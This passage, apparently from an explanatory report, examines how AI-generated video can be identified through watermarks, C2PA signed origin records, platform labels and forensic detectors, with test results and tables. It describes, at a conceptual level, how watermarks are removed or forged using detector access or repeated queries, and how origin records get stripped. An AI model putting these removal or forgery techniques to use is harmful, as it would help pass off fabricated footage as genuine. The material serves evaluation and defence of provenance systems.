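| StegaStamp | After generation | Cropping and compression | 0.001 seconds |
| Video Seal | After generation | Heavy random noise | 0.046 seconds |
| VideoShield | During generation | Cropping and noise | 10.9 seconds |

Blurring the video did little harm to the watermarks, nor did averaging, swapping or removing frames. Compression did more damage. REVMark and StegaStamp began to fail even when the compressed video still looked good, and all four methods missed more marks once compression noticeably degraded the picture. Compression removed marks more readily from cartoons than from realistic scenes, probably because cartoons have flat areas of colour that leave less room to hide a signal.

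Only Video Seal withstood cropping, which matters because people often crop wide videos to fit a phone. *Video Seal* (2024) reports its developers' own figures for the share of bits that the decoder recovers. The share was 0.99 for both unaltered and scaled-down video, 0.97 after a moderate crop and 0.80 after a tight one. With Video Seal's 96-bit payload and the threshold in the table above, a share of 0.80 would nearly always be enough to pass, but with the 32-bit payload and a threshold of 28, only about 20% of marked clips would pass. Turning the picture by 90 degrees reduced the share to 0.49, no better than guessing, although a detector could try all four orientations.

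Results for older image watermarks conflict with the finding that changes to frames do little harm. In tests of a new method, VidMark, *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) found that two older methods recovered only 50% to 70% of bits after frame averaging or small shifts in timing. Even at 70%, the test that requires at least 28 of 32 bits to match would catch only about 2% of marked clips. One of the older methods, HiDDeN, dates from 2018, so later progress may explain part of the difference. VidMark spreads each bit across space and time, so damage to a few frames does not erase it.

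Methods that hide more information lose some of this robustness. *VideoMark* describes a method that hides 512 bits in every frame. Its watermark held up well when frames were swapped, inserted or deleted, but the large payload made it less robust to strong blur, resizing and H.264 compression.

These tests mostly apply one alteration at a time, but a clip may go through several before it reaches a neighbourhood page. In *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring durability, the probability that an initially readable mark can still be read after the changes a file typically undergoes as it circulates. They report that marks often fail outside the workflow they were designed for.

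Filming a screen with a phone damages a watermark in several ways at once, because the new recording has different pixels, timing and lighting, and the phone's microphone picks up the sound of the room. Jiang and colleagues did not include screen filming among their alterations. StegaStamp was designed for printed photographs, so a mark can in principle survive being photographed, but that result concerns still pictures and is little evidence about a talking video with its soundtrack.

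### Deliberate removal

People can remove a watermark most easily when they know how the detector works. Jiang and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of access to the detector.

An attacker with a complete copy of the detector can calculate which small changes will make it fail. For all three methods tested, this attack could remove the mark from every video while leaving the video looking good. The researchers left VideoShield out of this test because it was too demanding for their equipment.

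An attacker who can only submit clips to the detector and see the results has to make small changes to a clip and keep the ones that help. This also worked, given enough attempts. Video Seal was the easiest target because its main weakness is random noise, which the changes resemble. In one version of the attack, the detector returned only "marked" or "unmarked", and most of the progress came within the first 100 queries. Hiding the detector's confidence score is therefore only a partial defence.

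An attacker without any access can use only ordinary editing. This removes some marks, as the cropping and compression results show, but the attacker cannot tell whether it has worked.

### Why no mark can resist every attacker

Better engineering may fix particular weaknesses, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without noticeably reducing quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes.

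One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original prompt. Zhang and colleagues expect this to hold because checking an output is usually easier than producing one. The other assumption is that the attacker has a tool for making small random changes. Each change must have at least some minimum probability of preserving quality, and repeated changes must be able to reach the whole range of good outputs.

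The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality has not dropped, discards it otherwise, and repeats. After enough steps, the result hardly depends on the starting point. The secret key influenced only that starting point, because the tool that makes the changes does not use the key. The final output is therefore like one chosen without knowing the key, which the detector flags only at its false positive rate. A useful detector has to keep that rate very low, so the attacker almost always succeeds.

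The formal theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, where ε is the false positive rate, or 45% when ε is 10%. The rate is halved because the basic version assumes that the process works only for starting outputs of at least median quality. If the process is assumed to work for nearly all outputs, the success rate rises to almost 1 − ε.

The assumption about small changes may fail when a prompt has only one good answer, but Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can watermark such an output either, because a watermark also requires a choice among good alternatives. Their argument is convincing for video, where thousands of different gestures, camera angles and backgrounds would suit the mayor's speech equally well.

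The number of steps the attack needs is a more serious limit. Under the theorem, it grows with the time the process takes to reach a result that no longer depends on its starting point, and nobody has established how long that is for video. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text and still images. For images, they repainted one small random square at a time, using a model weaker than the one that had made the image, and kept 100 changes. One of the two image watermarks they tested was Stable Signature, which Meta's researchers build into the generator itself. Before the attack, the chance of an unmarked image matching the watermark equally well was about 6 in a million. Afterwards it was 6 in 100, too high for a match to count as evidence of a watermark. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, rated the original images slightly higher.

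A forger must meet stricter requirements than the attacker in the theorem, because the altered clip must still look like the mayor and contain the same words. The theorem's argument still holds if the definition of quality includes those requirements, but fewer changes are allowed. The face, lips and background must also stay consistent from frame to frame, which makes each change to a video harder than repainting part of a photograph.

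The theorem assumes that the attacker's tools are worse than the generator that made the clip. A forger with an equally good open-weight generator can use it to make the clip without a watermark, which may be a bigger threat to watermarking than any removal attack.

Zhang and colleagues still think weak watermarks are useful against people who make little effort to remove them. Someone who posts a clip straight from an app will probably leave the mark in place. For these clips, the figures on compression and cropping matter more than the theorem.

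### False marks on genuine clips

An attacker can also add an AI watermark to a genuine recording. Suppose a resident films the mayor admitting that officials knew the water was contaminated. If the mayor's allies post a copy with a forged watermark, a detector will flag it as AI-generated, and the mayor can dismiss the recording as fake.

Jiang and colleagues found that for an attacker with a complete copy of the detector, forgery was easier than removal because it required smaller changes. They attribute this to developers training detectors to withstand removal while largely ignoring forgery. Forgery was much harder for attackers who could only submit clips and see the results. In one such attack, the false positive rate stayed close to zero even after 1,000 queries. Only a small fraction of possible videos match a given payload, so an attacker can easily remove a watermark by trial and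 error but will rarely forge one that way.

The number of frames that must pass the test also affects the risks of removal and forgery. If a detector counts a video as marked when only a few frames pass, an attacker has to alter nearly every frame to remove the watermark but only a few to forge it. Requiring half the frames to pass makes forgery harder and removal easier. A platform that wants to label AI clips might prefer the lenient rule, while a court deciding whether a recording is genuine should prefer the strict one.

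A genuine mark can mislead as well. If the mayor's office uses an AI tool to clean up a real recording, the tool may mark the result even though the mayor said every word. In *Rethinking Visual Provenance*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) give the similar example of an animation made mostly by people that carries a mark because of one generated texture. They conclude that a mark does not establish whether the event shown took place, and that AI may have been used even if there is no mark.

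### SynthID and who may hold the detector

SynthID is the most widely used of these systems with public usage figures. It is Google DeepMind's family of hidden marks for pictures, video, sound and text. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the company designed the marks to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion pictures and video frames. A year later, the company put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026). The two totals use different units, so they do not give a rate of growth.

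Google says that while developing its picture watermark, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a mark that they could identify only 40% to 60% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Outside raters then looked for faults in single pictures, which is closer to what users experience. Sketches, logos and black-and-white pictures needed special attention because they have few places to hide a signal.

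The published comparison with rival methods tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, on still pictures. It measured how many marks each method missed when the false positive rate was 0.1%. At that rate, a platform checking a million genuine pictures would wrongly flag about 1,000. SynthID-O led its rivals on quality and robustness, but the comparison did not test the mark on a compressed clip of someone talking.

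Keeping the detector private makes it safer from attack, but a resident who wants to check the mayor's clip then cannot use it. Opening it to the public lets anyone check a clip, including attackers who want to test their changes. If Google published the detector itself, rather than just access to it, attackers would have complete access, and every method that Jiang and colleagues tested failed under that condition. Developers of open watermarks such as Video Seal and AudioSeal, whose code anyone can download, face that risk from the start unless they train a private version.

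For more than a year, Google limited its SynthID Detector website to selected testers. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced that it was open to everyone. Users can upload a picture, video or sound file, but the detector stays on Google's servers. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), Google prohibits bulk queries and deletes uploads once it has returned a result, but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

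The ban on bulk queries fits the experimental evidence that attackers without a copy of the detector need many attempts. But an attack that makes most of its progress in 100 queries may pass for ordinary use, especially if the attacker cares about only one clip and spreads the queries over several accounts. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

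According to Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, the website reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Simons says that finding one "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Finding no mark is much weaker evidence that a file is real. ByteDance is not on the list, so the website could find no mark in a clip of the mayor made with Seedance, or in one made with an open-weight model. A resident who does not know which companies take part could easily take that result as confirmation that the mayor said it.

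## Signed origin records and platform labels

A watermark can hold only a short payload, but a signed record attached to a file can describe in detail how the file was made. The main open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which also calls them Content Credentials. Microsoft co-founded the coalition in 2021, and more than 6,000 members and affiliates now support the standard, according to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*.

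### Making and checking a record

Suppose a generator has just finished the clip of the mayor, and its developer follows the standard. The developer's software first writes statements about the clip, called assertions. The standard defines 20 kinds, and every record must contain two of them (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and has a field that identifies work done by AI. The other ties the record to the file. Optional assertions can cover the tool, the time and the material that went into the clip, including the prompt.

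The tie is a hash, a short code computed from a file in such a way that any change to the file produces a different code. One common type is 256 bits long, so the chance that an altered clip would match by luck is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The software computes a hash of the clip and puts it in an assertion. It then computes a hash of each assertion and lists those hashes in a summary called the claim. Finally, it signs the claim. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. In symbols:

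h = H(clip)

c = [H(a₁), H(a₂), …, H(aₙ)]

s = Sign(c, secret key)

Here H is the hash function, a₁ is the assertion that contains h, and s is the signature on the claim c. If someone changes the mayor's words, the clip no longer matches h. If they update h to match, a₁ changes, so its hash no longer matches the one in c. If they update c as well, s is no longer valid, and they cannot make a new signature without the secret key.

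The signature belongs to the company or device that made the record, not to the person who typed the prompt. The record includes a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms who holds a public key. Web browsers check websites with the same technology. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and companies can apply to join through a conformance programme that sets security requirements.

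A resident who receives the clip can open it in a checking tool. The tool checks the signature with the public key, traces the certificate to an authority on the trust list, and recomputes the clip's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It can also check that the authority had not revoked the certificate. Because certificates expire, signers can add a time stamp from an independent service, which shows that the record existed while the certificate was valid.

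If the mayor's press officer trims the clip in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one inside the file. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the newest record the active one. Only the active record's hash can match the trimmed file, so the editing program checks the older record before changing the clip and writes the result into the new one. A later reader has to trust the program's check, because the untrimmed clip is usually no longer available.

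C2PA advises software to add records only at significant points, such as creation or export, because each record needs a new signature. If an editor crops a clip in a program that ignores the standard, the clip no longer matches its record. If someone then opens the cropped clip in a program that supports the standard, the company behind that program vouches for the crop when it signs a new record, though that record may not mention the crop.

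### What a valid record proves

A valid record shows who signed the file, that the file has not changed since, and that the statements in the record are the signer's own. If the generator's developer had signed a record marking the mayor's clip as AI-made, that would be strong evidence that nobody filmed the speech.

A record that lists a camera as the source does not prove that the scene is true. Gao and colleagues distinguish a "production event", such as a single generation or export, from the event a video depicts, and a signature covers only the production event. A camera can accurately sign a recording of a screen playing a fake video. Jia and colleagues add that a valid signed history can omit the event in dispute.

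An accurate origin record can mislead, as can a watermark on a real recording that someone has cleaned up with AI. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes how an attacker could make one trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that it looks fake on a website that displays only "AI". The paper recommends that checking tools show which area changed, along with a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

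The opposite deception makes a generated picture look like a photograph. In one version that Young and colleagues describe, an attacker removes the picture's marks and signs it again as a camera photograph, using a certificate stolen from someone's device. The signature is technically valid, so stopping this attack depends on someone noticing the theft and on the authority revoking the certificate before too many people have checked the picture.

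A missing origin record is not evidence that a video is real or that it is fabricated. On whether people should distrust media without a record, C2PA says "Maybe" and advises against drawing any conclusion from the absence alone. Most genuine recordings have no record because most cameras do not make them. A clip from an open-weight model may also lack one, since the person running the model decides what to attach. Young and colleagues expect that most files will lack usable evidence of origin until more companies adopt the standard.

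### One Sora clip on its way to a neighbourhood page

According to OpenAI, the 2025 launch of Sora included C2PA records, a visible watermark that moved around the frame, and internal tools for recognising its own output. In 2026 OpenAI said that every video also had an invisible signal, that many visible watermarks included the creator's name, and that the internal tools searched by picture and sound.

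OpenAI has not published how that search works, but it resembles a fingerprint lookup. A fingerprint is an identifier computed from how a clip looks or sounds. Similar clips get similar fingerprints, whereas a hash changes completely if one pixel changes. The company keeps the fingerprints on its own servers, so nobody can strip one from a file, though someone can alter the clip until it no longer matches.

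Sora blocked videos of public figures, but in early 2026 a forger could have used it to invent a spokesperson for a town's water company who announces that the tap water is unsafe. The clip's signed origin record could have disappeared as soon as the forger saved it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that Sora's download button kept the record, while the browser's "Save as" command produced a copy without one. But in a user's tests, described in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, downloads with the visible mark had no record, and only the unmarked downloads available on the $200-a-month Pro plan had one.

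OpenAI may have changed the system between these tests, or the result may have depended on the account or the download method. Either way, some files that users could save had no record, although OpenAI said all Sora videos had one. The Sora version for software developers added neither a record nor a visible mark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

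If the forger records the screen, the result is a new file that contains whatever was visible and audible but not the signed origin record. Re-encoding the clip to make it smaller changes the data, so the hash no longer matches even if the software copies the record across. Many programs drop the record altogether. When The Washington Post tested uploads to eight platforms, all eight removed it.

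| Step | C2PA record | Visible mark | Imperceptible mark | Stored fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Depends on the method and account | Kept, except on some Pro downloads | Kept | Matches |
| Screen recording | Lost | Kept if it is in the recorded area | Uncertain | Probably matches |
| Re-encoding | Lost or invalid | Kept | Usually kept, but heavy compression can destroy it | Usually matches |
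| Upload | Lost on all eight platforms tested | Kept unless someone crops it out | Depends on compression and cropping | Usually matches |

Tests on Sora clips support only the column for records and part of the column for visible marks. The entries for imperceptible marks are based on research on other watermarks, and those for fingerprints on what fingerprints are designed to withstand. OpenAI described its internal search tools as highly accurate but kept them private, so outsiders could not measure how often they recognised a reposted clip.

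The table also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the clip's origin. Within weeks of Sora's launch, free websites offered to erase the visible mark, and NewsGuard analysts used one in a test that The Decoder described. Even an intact record helps only people who check it with the right tool. When The Decoder gave ChatGPT a Sora video that still had its record, ChatGPT replied that it could find none.

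### Recovering a lost record

Because files lose their records so easily, the standard allows a company to store a copy of the record online and link it to the clip in a second way, using either a fingerprint or an imperceptible watermark that carries a reference number. A checking tool that finds no record in the file reads the watermark, or computes the clip's fingerprint and searches for a similar one, and then retrieves the stored copy.

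Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that such a tool might get from the record, the watermark and the fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence. In all of these, either the file still has a valid record with a matching hash, or a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

The second situation is rarer than it may seem. A copy that has lost only its record will pass the hash check, but it will fail once a platform has compressed it. For an ordinary reposted clip, the watermark would lead to a low-confidence result. Young and colleagues advise companies not to show such results to the public without clearly distinguishing them, but would still give them to investigators. A reporter who retrieved a record of a Sora video showing a water company spokesperson could ask OpenAI for the original and compare it with the clip, even though the hashes differed.

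Fingerprints have the advantage that a company can compute them for old clips without altering them. The risk is a false match, which would attach one clip's history to another. If each comparison has a false-match rate f and the company stores N fingerprints, the chance that an unrelated clip matches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

When f is 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one false match is about 1% with 100,000 stored fingerprints, 10% with a million and 63% with 10 million. A large generator can produce millions of clips, so it needs a much stricter test, which misses more genuine copies. The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, which is doubtful when many stored items look alike.

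*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) benchmarked openly available methods and found that watermarks and fingerprints both miss a considerable number of copies. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, the best image fingerprint recognised 75.5% of altered copies, but its developers had trained it on data restricted to non-commercial use. The best method that a company could freely deploy recognised 65.0%. In a test of both watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered images, at least one of the two worked for 69%. Watermarks recovered more of the videos, and fingerprints more of the audio.

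Watermarks can also interfere with fingerprints. Adding a watermark changed the fingerprints of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched under ISCC, an open international standard. A company should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, or it may fail to recognise its own pictures. In September 2026, C2PA's list of methods for linking clips to stored records included 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. A tool that supports only some of them will miss records that other companies have stored.

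### Records made by cameras

A camera or phone can also make a record at the moment of capture, typically containing details of the device, a small copy of the picture and the hash, all signed with the device's key. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and several Nikon, Leica and Canon cameras among the products that do this. If a resident filmed the mayor's real speech with such a device, the record would help to rebut a false claim that AI had made the footage.

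These records are only as reliable as the device that signs them. An online service signs on computers that its own staff control, but the owner of a laptop or camera can tamper with the software that writes the statements, so that false statements carry a valid signature. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, and recommend building in a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that even the owner cannot easily alter. Phones are easier to secure than personal computers because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed their built-in restrictions. The standard now records a security level in the certificate, so a checking tool could treat a well-protected phone differently from an ordinary program.

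Privacy is the main objection to records made at capture. Someone who films police violence may be in danger if the file reveals who they are, where they stood or which device they used. C2PA replies that its core standard does not require the name of whoever made the recording, and that identity is an optional extension. A human rights group can also use compatible software to remove sensitive statements, leaving a note that it has done so. Microsoft has explored pseudonymous and anonymous signing and released a prototype.

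This reply works better for names than for other identifying clues. The person filming may not know what the device has recorded, and redaction protects them only if the file reaches a careful organisation before the authorities. The footage may also show where they were standing. Fingerprints add another risk, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from several widely used kinds of fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues warn that a fingerprint written into a record could therefore reveal the picture to anyone who reads the record.

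A second objection is that origin records could disadvantage people who cannot or will not use these devices. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of recordings without origin records as such records become common. C2PA does not intend to create a two-tier system, but it cannot control how viewers react. Witnesses with older phones or intermittent internet access could find it harder to defend genuine footage.

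### Whether platforms keep records and show labels

In October 2025 The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA record, and posted it with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. None of the eight platforms kept the record or let users see it. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the clip's origin, in a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" that they had to open the video's description to find.

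Platforms process uploads automatically, so a single clip gives a fair indication of whether they removed origin records at the time, but it is a poorer guide to how often they add labels. The online publication Indicator tested labelling on a larger scale. Over three weeks in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%).

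Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, which should have been the easiest to recognise.

Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. Labelling also depended on the tool that made the file and the device used to upload it.

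Some of the failures began before the upload. Meta did not appear to attach C2PA records to images and videos made on its meta.ai service, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee. A platform that looks only for records would find nothing in those files. The audit's percentages therefore reflect the whole chain from generator to label, not just the platforms' ability to detect marks.

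In a smaller check, Young and colleagues made an image on 17 February 2026 and signed it with a C2PA record. LinkedIn showed the record automatically. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared in their examples after the uploader chose to disclose the use of AI, which a forger would not do.

The platforms have given few public explanations. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that the C2PA standard was one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, Snapchat, TikTok and X did not respond. After the first Indicator audit, Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave information only on background. They did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

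In 2024, TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use C2PA records to label AI-generated video, while Meta and Pinterest promised this only for images. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in the coalition, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to users. A missing label therefore does not prove that the platform failed to detect the record.

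Critics blame the poor results on a lack of will. "Tech platforms have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow," Brendan Quinn, who heads a standards body for the news industry, told Indicator. LinkedIn's results partly support him, since it showed the record in the Microsoft check and came joint first in Indicator's second audit. But platforms do face a technical obstacle, because compressing a video breaks its original hash. To keep a valid record, a platform would have to check the old one, compress the clip, and sign a new record that includes the old one. The standard provides for this, and Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore it. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, asked companies to say specifically what was blocking them so that others could help.

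Platforms will have a stronger incentive to keep such records from January 2027, when California will start requiring large ones to do so where feasible. But all of these tests used clips from well-known companies, and the testers did not try to remove the marks. This was the easiest case, and the platforms still missed many of the clips. If a forger removes the marks or uses a generator that adds none, a platform has only the picture and sound to examine.

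## Detecting unmarked clips by analysis

Most forensic detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of clips labelled real or fake. The network gives each new clip a score, and the operator sets a threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. It doesn't depend on the threshold used to label a clip fake. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has 100%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real footage.

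### What detectors look for

Some detectors look for traces of the generator, such as the faint regular patterns that can appear when it expands compressed video into full frames. Early detectors searched pictures for such patterns, as Jia and colleagues explain. Later ones use a diffusion model to reconstruct a picture and then measure the error, because the model may reconstruct generated pictures differently from photographs. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of the expansion step over time.

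Other detectors compare frames. One of them, D3, measures how smoothly a clip changes. In simplified form, if x_t is a list of numbers describing frame t, D3 calculates

a_t = (x_{t+1} − x_t) − (x_t − x_{t−1})

D3 measures how quickly the change from frame to frame is itself changing, like acceleration in physics, and scores a clip by the standard deviation of that measure. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) instead tracks the measurements that identify a face, on the expectation that they will vary too much when software has mapped one person's face badly onto another's, and too little when it has failed to capture complex expressions.

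Detectors can also compare the picture with the sound. The simplest check is whether the lips and the speech line up in time, but *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) points out that this check becomes less sensitive once an editing tool has repaired the lip sync. Another method compares a transcript of the sound with one lip-read from the picture. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) compares lip movements with the position of the head, which may not match if a forger has redrawn only the mouth. In its tests, many detectors that used a single type of signal did little better than guessing on lip-sync fakes. If a generator makes the face and voice together, the lips may match both the speech and the head.

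*PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether events in a clip obey physical laws. In one generated clip, a bouncing ball rebounded to 0.64 metres and later to 0.75 metres, although a ball that nobody touches should lose height. The system was right about 70% of the time on a mixture of real clips and clips generated by Seedance 2.0, and 72% of the time when the generated clips came from Veo 3.1 Fast. A general-purpose AI model that inspected the same clips was right 54% and 57% of the time, respectively. However, the system has few events to measure in a clip of someone standing and talking, such as a mayor at a lectern.

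### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector trained on face swaps may learn to find the place where the new face meets the original head. A fully generated clip has no such join, so the detector may miss it. Jia and colleagues observe that early detectors were better at recognising one production method than synthetic pictures in general.

A detector may also learn accidental features of its training data. In several collections of fakes, the fake clips began with a short silence, so a detector could score well by checking for it. *MOZAIC* (2026), a test set of 137,745 talking-head clips, removes this kind of shortcut by giving every clip the same opening silence and final encoding, and by evening out brightness and loudness. It also passes the genuine voices through the software that turns a voice model's output into sound, so that traces of that software don't give the fakes away.

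Ordinary handling also causes failures. Jia and colleagues cite a comparison of still-image detectors in which one based on reconstruction error correctly classified 79.4% of all pictures but only 1.4% of those that had been digitised again, for example by scanning or photographing them.

### Clips collected in 2024

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on material that people had encountered, taken from social media posts and uploads to TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service used by journalists and later the public. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing original recordings, reading fact-checks and looking for signs of AI, and excluded anything they could not classify.

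The table gives AUROC for three open-source video detectors on the data their developers had used and on the new collection. For the last column, Chandra and colleagues retrained each detector on 60% of the collection and tested it on the rest.

| Detector | Original test data | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 96 | 63 | 82 |
| FTCN | 87 | 50 | 71 |
| Styleflow | 95 | 51 | 56 |

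The paper reports an average fall of 50% for video, but the scores in its table imply about 41%. Two of the three detectors dropped to the level of guessing. The best of six commercial video detectors scored 79 and classified 78% of clips correctly.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, because pairs of labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of items. But two labellers can agree and both be wrong, and the labellers could search the web while the detectors had only the file. The collection is also harder to judge than ordinary social media content, because people submitted clips they could not judge themselves.

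Some of the errors matter for the scams described earlier. Accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mixed real and fake faces, as would appear in a news broadcast combining a genuine presenter with a fabricated interview. Background music, which forgers often add, lowered accuracy on audio by about 18%.

### Fully generated scenes

Few of the 2024 clips resembled the speaking scenes that generators can now make. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to the mayor's clip. They selected 271 genuine five-second clips of one person speaking at a podium, in a studio or directly to a camera, and rejected any with on-screen text or a second face. An AI model described each clip from four of its frames. The researchers gave the descriptions to seven generators, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, and gave the three open-weight generators the first frame of each clip as well.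 This produced 2,420 fakes that resembled the genuine clips in subject and setting, but the test did not include sound.

They then ran nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table shows AUROC for the best detector and for two that analyse movement over time.

| Detector | Earlier face fakes | All DF26 clips | Veo 3.1 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | 89.9 | 69.7 | 76.6 |
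| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 | 26.7 |
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 | 29.6 |

GenD-PE's average rises to 72.7 if every generator counts equally. Scores vary widely by generator. PwTF-DVD scored 92.9 on clips that the open-weight Wan 2.2 made from text, but it rated Veo's fakes as more genuine than real footage.

Newer training data greatly improved detection in some cases. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on podium clips from one open-weight generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on the other two settings. Its score rose from 76.6 to 95.6 on Veo 3.1 and from 66.5 to 96.8 on Grok Imagine, though it had not been trained on clips from either. Its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70, and training on clips from another generator, LTX 2.3, lowered its average. Adding clips from a recent generator therefore may not prepare a detector for the next one. Some of the gain may also have come from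 processing the training and test clips in the same way.

Analysing sound did not make detection reliable in the tests reported in *MVAD* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). The collection contains 121,000 clips that combine real or generated video with real or generated sound. Automated checks, an AI model and ten human experts filtered out poor fakes. Six detectors trained on Sora 2 clips were tested on clips from newer or different generators, such as Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0. The best, LipFD, which compares lips with sound, averaged 66.2% accuracy. D3 caught every clip from another generator, Vidu Q2, but was right only 52% of the time because it also flagged nearly all the genuine clips.

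H.264 video compression changed most detection scores very little in tests by Hu and colleagues, although they call it the most harmful alteration they tested. Random noise did more damage to one detector, AVFF, cutting its recall on fully generated clips from 48% to 1%. The collection of clips includes animals, objects and scenery, so its averages are only a rough guide to clips of people speaking.

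### When most clips are genuine

Even a much better detector would struggle to police a platform. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 clip in 200 is fake and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Any detector that good would have an AUROC of at least 85.5, well above GenD-PE's original average on DF26. Of 10,000 clips, 50 are fake and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags about 498 of the 9,950 genuine clips. The share of flagged clips that are fake is:

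45 / (45 + 498) ≈ 8%

To make even half the flagged clips fake, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45% with the same recall.

A second detector could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it also performed as well as the first, a clip that both flagged would have a 62% chance of being fake. But detectors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and Jia and colleagues warn that two apparently independent signals can fail together. They consider a detector's score enough to decide which clips to review first, but far too weak to support a public accusation.

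### Where detectors help

A detector's flags are more likely to be correct in a newsroom because reporters mostly check clips that someone already doubts. If half the clips were fake, about 95% of those flagged by the same illustrative detector would be fake. Reporters can also look for evidence outside the file. The people who labelled Deepfake-Eval-2024 searched for quotations and compared clips with full-length originals, as fact-checkers did with the Carney address. A reporter with the mayor's clip could ask the town hall whether the speech took place and look for other recordings of it.

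A bank that receives a suspicious call can ring the customer back on a number it already holds, so a false alarm takes a few minutes to resolve. The best commercial audio detector that Chandra and colleagues tested caught 84% of the fakes and was right 89% of the time. This result probably overstates its performance, because the labellers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The recordings also came from the web, not from telephone lines.

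Banks that verify customers through an app could also check how the phone moves during a selfie. If a fraudster feeds a fabricated video into the app in place of the camera's picture, the phone's movement may not match it. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) analysed 375 recordings of this movement from 30 people and found it useful as an extra check, but they tested it on stand-ins for attacks, not real ones.

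For a prominent person, a detector can ask whether the speaker moves like that person, whatever software made the clip. Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, built such a model from 506 minutes of genuine video of Ukraine's president, after a fake had shown him surrendering. They measured 20 features of his face and head and 12 of his arms and hands, then calculated how strongly each pair moved together:

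32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs

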